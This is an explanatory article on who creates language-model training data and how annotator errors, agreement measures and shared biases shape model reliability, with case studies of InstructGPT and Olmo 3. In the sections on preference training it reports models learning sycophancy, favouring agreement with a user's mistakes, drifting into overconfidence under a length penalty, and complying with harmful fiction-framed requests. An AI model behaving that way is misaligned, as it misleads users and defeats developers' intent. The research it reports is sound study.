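# Who creates training data for language models, and how the choice between experts, crowdworkers, users and machines affects reliability

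## The jobs in making training data and who does them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from training data. Much of that data already existed on websites and in scientific papers, but developers also need material created specifically for training, namely sample questions with good answers and records of which of two answers is better. Paid workers, specialists, researchers, chatbot users and, increasingly, other language models produce this material. Each source makes its own kinds of mistakes, and some of them carry over into the trained model's behaviour.

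### Where data enters a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The larger version of Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Few of the people who wrote that text had a language model in mind. However, the line between such text and material made for training is less clear than it was. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a further 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

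Post-training comes next and uses much smaller amounts of purpose-made data to shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In its older form, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

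In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers and a separate scorer rates them. The scorer can be a reward model, a second language model using a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points), or an automatic check, such as a program that compares a solution's final number with the known result. The open recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

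### Prompts, answers and judgements

Creating a unit of post-training data involves up to three jobs: writing a prompt, answering it, and judging the answer or ranking it against others. These jobs call for different abilities, so developers often give them to different producers. For example, anyone with a legal problem can write a realistic legal question, but answering it takes a lawyer. Someone who couldn't write the answer may still notice that one draft is clearer than another.

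This is why "human data" and "synthetic data", the usual labels for whole datasets, are misleading. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of preference pair for training a model to refuse unsafe requests. In the first kind, a person wrote the preferred answer, a refusal, and the model wrote the other reply. In the second, the model wrote both, after the developers instructed it to refuse for the preferred answer. The developers adopted the second kind. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese models that each answered the same prompt several times. A judge model scored the answers, and the developers trained each model on its best and worst. Even if people had written every prompt in such a collection, "human data" would be the wrong label for the answers and the ranking, because models produced both.

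Somebody has to write automatic checks too. A program that marks code by running tests is only as reliable as those tests, which a language model may have written.

### The five sources

Developers or intermediary firms pay crowdworkers and contractors to write or label data, without requiring them to know a particular subject. Crowdworkers pick up small tasks on an open platform, while contractors usually stay with one project for longer and often have to pass a test first. Developers choose domain experts for their training or professional experience, such as physicians for medical answers. Dataset authors are researchers who design and publish a dataset and write or label part of it themselves. Users talk to a deployed model for their own purposes, and the developer collects their prompts, reactions or ratings. Models also generate training data, including the model being trained when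 its own answers are added to the data.

The categories overlap somewhat. For example, a contractor may hold a doctorate. The category here depends on why the developer picked the person. A chemist counts as an expert when hired to check reaction mechanisms, but as a contractor when hired to rank general chat answers.

### InstructGPT, 2022

The documentation for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT, is unusually clear about who did what. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened candidates partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions, asking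 contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Contractors had to write the earliest prompts because customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions, which it followed poorly. The contractors invented some tasks freely and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. In the supervised fine-tuning data, contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts and customers wrote the other 1,430. The contractor count somewhat overstates the amount of writing, since the team made several prompts from one instruction by swapping its worked examples. Contractors also wrote the answers.

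For the reward model the shares turned round. Customers supplied 26,584 of 33,207 prompts, about 80%. Models wrote the answers, and contractors ranked between four and nine of them per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model assigns a score r to an answer y to a prompt x, and its training minimises, on average over the pairs,

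−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other.

The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels. The model in training wrote the answers, and the reward model graded them by a standard it had learned from a few dozen people. So machines did two of the three jobs in the final stage of the best-known example of learning from human feedback. The people who had taught the reward model were not the customers who had asked the questions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misread what the customer wanted.

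### Olmo 3, 2025

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and Olmo 3.1, a version trained for longer, on 12 December, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement. It published the training data along with the models, so readers can trace much of where each part came from. The table shows six parts of the supervised fine-tuning data for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Together they make up about four fifths of that data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, and GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model.

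| Part | Examples | Source of the prompts | Writer of the answers | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 752,997 | An earlier open dataset, OpenThoughts 3 | QwQ-32B | Reasoning must be complete |
| Python algorithms | 466,676 | Several earlier code collections | QwQ-32B | Tests that GPT-4.1 wrote |
| Precise instructions | 356,252 | Earlier datasets with added constraints; prompts generated from invented personas | QwQ-32B | A program for each constraint |
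| Many languages | 97,156 | Aya, an earlier multilingual dataset | DeepSeek R1 | General filters |
| Safety | 86,224 | Three research datasets | DeepSeek R1 | General filters |
| Chat | 82,856 | Chatbot users (WildChat) and OpenAssistant | DeepSeek R1 | General filters |

The whole set has 2,253,916 examples, nearly 180 times as many as InstructGPT's. Chatbot users whose conversations were collected in WildChat wrote the prompts for 76,209 of the examples, or 3.4%. The general filters removed, among other things, answers with traces of the teacher model: mentions of other developers, long runs of Chinese characters, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

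For preference training the team needed 200,000 pairs of answers. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. Nobody judged which answer was better. The team assumed that the larger model's was, and relied on the contrast between the two to improve Olmo. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone made Olmo worse, yet training on the pairs raised the smaller 7-billion-parameter Think model from 70.1 to 72.7 on an average of benchmarks.

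The Instruct model, which answers without written-out reasoning, was trained on a more mixed set of about 260,000 pairs. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged half of them. The team's first attempt at model-judged pairs used a better judge and better models to write the answers, but it gained nothing over the older Olmo 2 preference data (55.4 against 55.5 on average). Ettinger and colleagues suspected that all the answers had become too good to differ usefully. When they included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Adding the unjudged Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

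In the reinforcement learning stage, the Think model trained on its own answers to 104,869 prompts. Programs or test runs scored the answers to about four fifths of the prompts, which covered mathematics, code and precise instructions. Qwen3 32B scored the answers to the remaining 21,387 chat prompts between 0 and 1. A third of these chat prompts are college-level examination questions with answers by domain experts, one of the few places where the recipe explicitly mentions experts. For several of the code collections, a model wrote both the solution and the tests, which makes the tests less independent as a check. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, then discarded the failed tests. This filter would not catch a mistake shared by the solution and the tests.

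The researchers' own work was mostly selection. They chose the mixtures, set the filters and tried out candidate models with informal questions before picking one. Ai2 has since further reduced the human role in writing training data. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments, with a framework that automatically generates both the tasks and the environments.

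### How common each source is

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. People, mostly the datasets' own authors, wrote 70 of them by hand (48.6%). Another 26 expand human-written templates. One of these combines 26 sentence frames with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. Models, most often some version of GPT-3.5, fully generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 (20.6%). Very few of the datasets contain natural conversations between users and models.

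New datasets are also reusing older ones more often. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets drew some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. As a result, finding out who wrote a prompt more often requires consulting the paper for an earlier dataset.

These shares describe tests more than training material. Röttger and colleagues class 112 of the 144 datasets as meant only for evaluation, and six as examples of good conversations made specifically for training. One of the six, WildJailbreak, supplied 40,002 of the safety prompts in the table above. The review also covers only open data. Of the 16 leading model releases that reported any safety results, 11 used test data their developers had not disclosed.

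### Yardsticks, and two meanings of "reliable"

Accuracy is the share of answers or judgements that are correct, so it can be measured only when a correct answer exists. When there isn't one, as in choosing the better of two poems, researchers can still measure agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than accuracy, because annotators can share a misconception.

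Coverage is the range of topics, languages and difficulties in the data. User prompts are realistic but can cover topics unevenly. Ettinger and colleagues found one role-play character, Natsuki, 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, and they limited each character to ten appearances.

Domain fit is how closely the data resembles the situations in which people will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues tested its value by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public compilations of language tasks, FLAN and T0. They compared these models with one fine-tuned on about 13,000 answers written by contractors. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred the FLAN model in only 30% of comparisons and the T0 model in only 27%. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in public datasets, made up about 18% of what customers wanted,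 while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The advantage of the contractors' data did not extend to all tasks, and later reinforcement learning made the model worse than the original GPT-3 on several public benchmarks.

The practical measures of a data source are how much each usable example costs to produce and check, how soon it is ready, and how many examples the source can supply.

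A dataset is reliable if its answers and judgements are correct or, where no correct answer exists, if other competent annotators with the same instructions would mostly reproduce them. A model is reliable if it behaves acceptably and consistently in use, including in situations unlike any training example. One kind of reliability does not guarantee the other, because a model learns whatever regularities make the preferred answers more likely rather than looking up stored examples. The people who made the data may not have noticed all of those regularities.

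In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had examined the preference data for Ai2's Olmo model. Goodfire found that the data improved the model's general abilities, as measured by average benchmark scores, but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it.

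Annotators can find bad preference pairs, but a model may also learn preferences that can't be traced to a mislabelled pair. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, when asked to choose a sauce, named pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The models also acquired favourite brands, yet the brands that Olmo 3 came to pick appear in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer across 260,000 preference pairs. A search for brand names would miss indirect associations, so the cause may still lie in the data, but an annotator checking those pairs one at a time would have found no wrong label to correct.

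## How labelling errors are measured and how they reach the model

Developers rarely have a set of correct labels to check their training data against, so they usually estimate labelling error by giving some items to several annotators and comparing the labels.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure, percentage agreement, flatters the annotators when one label is much more common than the others, because two people who both say "safe" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that the two would reach if each labelled at random but kept their own label frequencies:

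κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Suppose annotators A and B each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 answers, and each calls 80 "safe" and 20 "unsafe". They agree on 80 answers, so their observed agreement, P_o, is 0.80. By chance, they would both say "safe" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "unsafe" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so their expected agreement, P_e, is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If both annotators had used the two labels equally often and still agreed on 80 answers, kappa would have been 0.60. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, uses the term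 "kappa paradox" for cases where kappa is low despite high raw agreement because one label dominates. A kappa is hard to interpret without the label frequencies, and researchers don't agree on what value counts as good.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. To calculate it, researchers divide the disagreement they found by the amount that chance alone would produce, then subtract the result from 1. For the table above, alpha is 0.38, almost the same as kappa. It also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which a one-point difference should count for less than a four-point one.

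For numerical ratings, researchers can use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or random error. Some versions of the ICC require raters to give the same scores. Others require only that their scores rise and fall together, so a rater who is always one point stricter does not lower the result. Some versions also describe a single rater, while others describe the average of several. If one rater has an ICC of 0.30, the average of three such raters has an ICC of about 0.56. An ICC of 0.56 reported without its version could therefore come from raters who are individually quite unreliable.

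None of these numbers measures accuracy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had a correct answer, exactly one contractor was right whenever two disagreed, but both could have been right or both wrong whenever they agreed, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.7% to 86.3%. It would be 83.6% if the contractors were equally skilled, better than chance and independent in their mistakes, but the agreement figure is no evidence that their mistakes were independent. Similarly, if every rater gives long answers an extra point, the ICC goes up, because the formula treats that point as a real difference between the answers. Near-perfect agreement among repeated labels from one model doesn't show that the labels are correct either.

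### What voting buys

Independence matters most when developers combine labels. Take three annotators who each choose correctly between two labels 80% of the time and who make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five annotators, the figure is 94.2%. If the annotators share a misconception that makes them all wrong on the same 10% of items, each must be right on 88.9% of the remaining items to keep an overall accuracy of 80%. Errors on those remaining items are again assumed to be independent.

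| | Independent mistakes | Same mistake on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Limit with unlimited votes | 100% | 90% |

The annotators with the shared misconception agree more often, yet their majority vote is less accurate. A developer who could see only the agreement rates would choose the less accurate group. Adding annotators doesn't help much, because going from five to a thousand raises the accuracy of this group's majority vote by one percentage point.

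### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to weight them, which they devised, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, to work out patients' "true response" from recorded answers. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table that lists, for each true label, how often the annotator assigns each possible label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that if these tables and the frequencies of the true labels were known, finding the most probable label for an item would be a direct application of Bayes' rule. The difficulty is that estimating the tables seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

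1. Take the majority label as the provisional truth for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional truth to fill in that annotator's confusion matrix, and count how common each true label is.
3. For each item and each possible true label, multiply the label's overall frequency by the probability, read from the matrices, that each annotator would have answered as they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
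4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an item that is 80% likely to be "safe" as 0.8 of a safe item, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose annotator A is wrong 10% of the time and annotators B and C are each wrong 40% of the time, on two equally common labels. A marks an answer as safe, while B and C mark it as unsafe. The weight for "safe" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and for "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the answer has an 80% probability of being safe, even though two of the three annotators marked it unsafe. The procedure can identify A as more accurate because, over many items, careful annotators tend to agree with one another more often than careless ones do. *DAiSEE* (2016) applied it to crowd labels of boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration in video clips. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several language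 models, and describes an extension, GLAD, that also estimates how difficult each item is.

The method depends on the assumption that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer gives no further information about another's. A shared misconception violates this assumption. If four out of five annotators believe the same falsehood, the method treats it as the truth and assigns a high error rate to the fifth, who was right. The method can also produce different estimates from different starting values, so its output needs checking against at least a few items with known answers.

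### Random and shared error in preference training

Preference training usually has only one judgement per pair, so there are no votes to combine, and the errors go straight into the reward. The formula for training InstructGPT's reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of how judges choose:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

Suppose that something flips each judgement at random with probability η. A true preference probability p then appears in the data as

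(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

As long as η is below ½, the result stays on the same side of ½ as p, so the better answer still wins more often than it loses, but by a smaller margin. If judges would prefer an answer 90% of the time, the reward gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The gap falls to 1.05 when 20% of labels are flipped, and to 0.32 when 40% are. More data can make up for this. For closely matched answers, telling which is better takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and about 25 times as many at 40%.

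Shared taste behaves differently. Suppose that annotators respond to an answer's quality q but also to some feature s, such as length or a confident tone, with strength b. The log odds of their choice are then

[q(x, y_w) − q(x, y_l)] + b[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)],

and the reward that fits their choices best is q + bs. Extra labels only make the estimate of b more precise. From the reward model's side there is no error to average out, since it has correctly learned what the annotators chose.

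Training then amplifies the taste. When a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ),

where π₀ is the starting model and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, among the starting model's own answers, with the exponential weight in this formula. A small example shows how far this can go. Annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5, and the starting model writes the longer version 30% of the time. With β = 1 the trained model writes it 41% of the time, with β = 0.25 it does so 76% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 98%. A mild preference among the annotators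 has become a near-certainty in the model. The same mechanism can produce flattery, since Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreement with a user's mistake above correction on roughly 30–40% of test prompts.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced preferences for features such as jargon from training data to reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. They then used GPT-4o to write pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and compared the choices of people and reward models. For jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The evidence is less clear for lists and other visible structure. When only one answer in a training pair was structured, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time.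 The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the GPT-4o pairs, but people also chose it in most of them.

Developers can try to remove a known shared taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which they had rewritten the rejected answer to exaggerate the unwanted feature. Disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, though it rose somewhat for structure and flattery. Penalising the feature directly can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause. Length and confidence both earn reward, and penalising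 length shifted the optimisation towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real correction from such a swap, so developers have to examine what the retrained model writes and measure features other than the penalised one.

### Experiments with added noise

Researchers measure the effect of random labelling errors by deliberately corrupting preference data. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and trained a much smaller model with DPO on summaries and dialogues. Up to about 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase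 lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with current models in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogue comparisons and the TL;DR Reddit summaries. The table gives the win rates of Llama-3.2-3B after preference training against the same model before it, as judged by GPT-5.

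| Method and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, HH | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Corrected DPO, HH | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Corrected DPO, TL;DR | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The corrected version changes the loss for a pair with reward gap Δ from −log σ(Δ) to

−log[ (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ], with a = η/(1 − η).

The ordinary loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label, and these include many mislabelled pairs. The corrected loss gives such pairs very little weight. The correction improved results even without added label flips, which is consistent with a good deal of noise in the original labels.

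*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 125,334 of the 321,600 labels in HH, or 39%, are noisy, and argues that noise in preference data concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, assuming that labels flip at a uniform rate understates the harm. Even when the average rate is 39%, more than half the labels on some prompts can be wrong, and for those prompts the reward gap reverses instead of shrinking. Such estimates also rely on a reference judge and count every disagreement with it as an error.

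### When cleaning the data helps

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Each method picks out suspect pairs and removes them or flips their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version of four datasets, then scored each resulting model's answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The scores below are comparable only within a column.

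| Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six reward models reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

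Of the 13 cleaning methods, only removal by majority vote beat the uncleaned data on all four datasets. Ten methods lowered the score on UltraFeedback, and eight did on HelpSteer2. When Yeh and Li ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by reward gap and removed the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, the score fell further at each step. With four other base models, majority removal again raised the score every time on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on HelpSteer2 it lowered the score for three and made almost no difference for the fourth.

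Reward models cleaned the data and a reward model scored the answers, so part of the gain may reflect a shared bias. GPT-4o also compared the answers and mostly favoured the model trained on majority-cleaned data. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o, but on a sample of only 50 comparisons from HH.

Removing suspect pairs probably works better than flipping their labels because many of them aren't mislabelled. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority had rejected in HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests to describe products without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, and swapping the winner doesn't improve them. Flipping can work where mislabelling is common. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH labels and 20% of TL;DR labels that a reward model contradicted, and DPO results improved on both datasets.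 In the benchmark, flipping by committee vote also helped on HH, but flipping by reward gap did not.

The kind of noise also matters. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs with a large difference in quality. This helped when the errors were concentrated among pairs of similar quality, even though it discarded over half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because those errors are just as common among pairs that are easy to judge. The filter used the same reward model that determined the correct labels in the experiment, so a developer with a less accurate filter should expect a smaller benefit.

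### Is disagreement noise or information?

All of these methods treat a label that departs from the consensus as a mistake. This makes sense where a correct answer exists, because annotators get tired, misread instructions and judge subjects they don't know, and the experiments above show that such errors make models measurably worse. Even on matters of taste, a model has to give some answer, and a developer can't train it towards two opposite ones at once. Low agreement may also come from vague instructions, as James notes, in which case the remedy is to write better instructions and discard the old labels.

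Those who want to keep disagreement point out that it often has a pattern. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that averaging produces a compromise that none of the experts holds, citing psychiatrists whose ratings diverged in consistent directions. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a model reproduce the individual scores of nine experts who had rated business proposals. When the model already had an expert's background, adding the expert's written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that experts partly judge by standards they can't put into words. This is weaker evidence of a pattern than the psychiatrists' ratings, because inconsistent scoring would produce much the same result and the experts wrote down their criteria only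 after scoring.

Pooled preference data can't distinguish labelling errors from real disagreement. If 60% of the labels favour a short answer over a long one, everyone may prefer the short answer and 40% of the labels may be slips, or six annotators in ten may prefer the short answer and the other four the long one. Bradley–Terry gives the same reward gap in both cases, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The corrected loss of Wang and colleagues, set for 40% noise, would recover a unanimous preference for the short answer, which is correct in the first case but ignores the preference of four annotators in ten in the second.

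Researchers can tell a slip from a real preference by having the same people judge similar pairs again. A real preference will repeat, and will also show up on other pairs that the same person judged, but a slip won't. The test requires a record of who gave which label, so it can't be run on a dataset that stores only the majority's choice.

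## Crowdworkers and contractors

Crowd platforms record which account gave each label, and most quality control in crowd work depends on that record.

### How a crowd task runs

Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) popularised this kind of work. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) explains how a requester breaks a job into short forms, then sets the payment for each form and the number of different accounts that should fill it in. The requester can limit the job to workers who have passed a short test, or whose earlier work other requesters have mostly accepted. Workers choose their tasks and do as many as they like, so a small number of them often do most of the work. Afterwards the requester approves the work or refuses payment, and can add a bonus. The accounts are anonymous, so one person can break the rules by answering the same question from several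 accounts.

Snow and colleagues kept their instructions short and gave an example of each label wherever they could. To catch careless workers, requesters can also mix in hidden test items, to which they already know the answers. The results can decide who stays on the job or how much each vote counts. In a simple version of this weighting, a worker who answers two-way questions correctly with probability a gets the weight

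log( a / (1 − a) ).

A worker with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one who guesses has a weight of 0. One who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, this weighting requires some expert labels. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version with separate error rates for each true label. It raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

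Contractors go through a longer hiring process. A writer for the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff answered a LinkedIn message recruiting postgraduates, sent a CV and went through an identity check. The writer then watched an onboarding video, read long guidelines on rating answers for accuracy, style and safety, and took an online test. The onboarding took seven or eight hours and paid US$350. Later pay varies widely. One contractor for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour for rating chatbot answers against a rubric. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites other Outlier workers who, counting unpaid time, put their real rate at about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

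### The case for pooled non-experts

Large annotated language datasets were slow and expensive to make in 2008. Snow and colleagues tested whether untrained people on MTurk could do the labeling instead of experts. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels and bought ten labels for each item.

| Task | What workers did | Ten workers pooled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Rate headlines for six emotions and overall tone | Correlation with experts 0.69 | A single expert: 0.60 |
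| Word similarity | Score 30 pairs of words from 0 to 10 | Correlation with earlier scores 0.952 | An earlier study: 0.958 |
| Entailment | Say whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agree on 91–96% |
| Order of events | Say which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Word sense | Choose among three meanings of "president" | 99.4% correct | Best program: 98% |

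All 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about 840 labels per dollar. On the emotion task, it took an average of four non-experts to match one expert, as measured by agreement with the other experts. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise required nine, and ten fell slightly short for fear.

Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the emotion ratings. On five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one non-expert label per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this was because several workers had contributed to each non-expert set, so no one person's habits dominated it. All the programs were weak, with average correlations of 0.137 when trained on non-expert labels and 0.122 when trained on expert ones.

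In the word-sense task, the workers' pooled answers differed from the expert labels only once. In a sentence about the Egyptian president, the expert label was "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers correctly rejected that meaning. A requester who had used this sentence as a hidden test item would have marked those nine correct answers wrong.

### Where pooling stops working

Each of the five tasks required a number or a multiple-choice answer, and an ordinary reader of English could do all of them. Far fewer people can tell whether a drug dose is safe, and asking more people doesn't make up for that. If the wrong answer sounds more plausible, so that each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer from five people is right 32% of the time, and from eleven people 25% of the time.

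Chatbot answers also take longer to check than headlines. A contractor may have to compare two answers of several hundred words and look up the facts in both. Paying per item then rewards rushing. If a comparison pays $1 and takes four minutes to do properly, a careful worker earns $15 an hour, while one who skims both answers and decides in a minute earns $60. The requester can't tell which worker was careful unless the pair is a test item or someone else labels it too.

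Hourly pay doesn't remove the pressure if the employer also sets a time for each task. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of those who had an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The union campaigns for these workers, and the survey measured their impressions rather than how many labels were wrong.

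Time pressure and tiredness may shift raters' judgements systematically, as well as adding random mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis to test. For example, tired raters might all favour the answer that is easier to skim.

Guidelines can have the same effect. Suppose a developer writes that contractors should prefer the "more complete" answer, and most of them take this to mean the longer one. Agreement will be high. If the person who chose the hidden test items read the guideline the same way, the few contractors who understood it as the developer intended will fail those items and be removed.

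Removing unreliable annotators can change the results considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two preference datasets and found that inconsistent annotators leaned in particular directions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency, because removing any group of annotators would have left fewer votes on each prompt and changed some verdicts.

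### Whether the design of the work is to blame

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that the trade-off requesters tend to assume between the quantity and quality of labels comes from the way platforms organise the work. They blame this partly on payment, which they say displaces people's own interest in a task. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Children who had drawn for a promised reward later spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. They also argue that when work is split into tasks that last a few seconds, workers lose sight of its purpose and start to take shortcuts. They contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce a lot of good text, and suggest collecting data through games.

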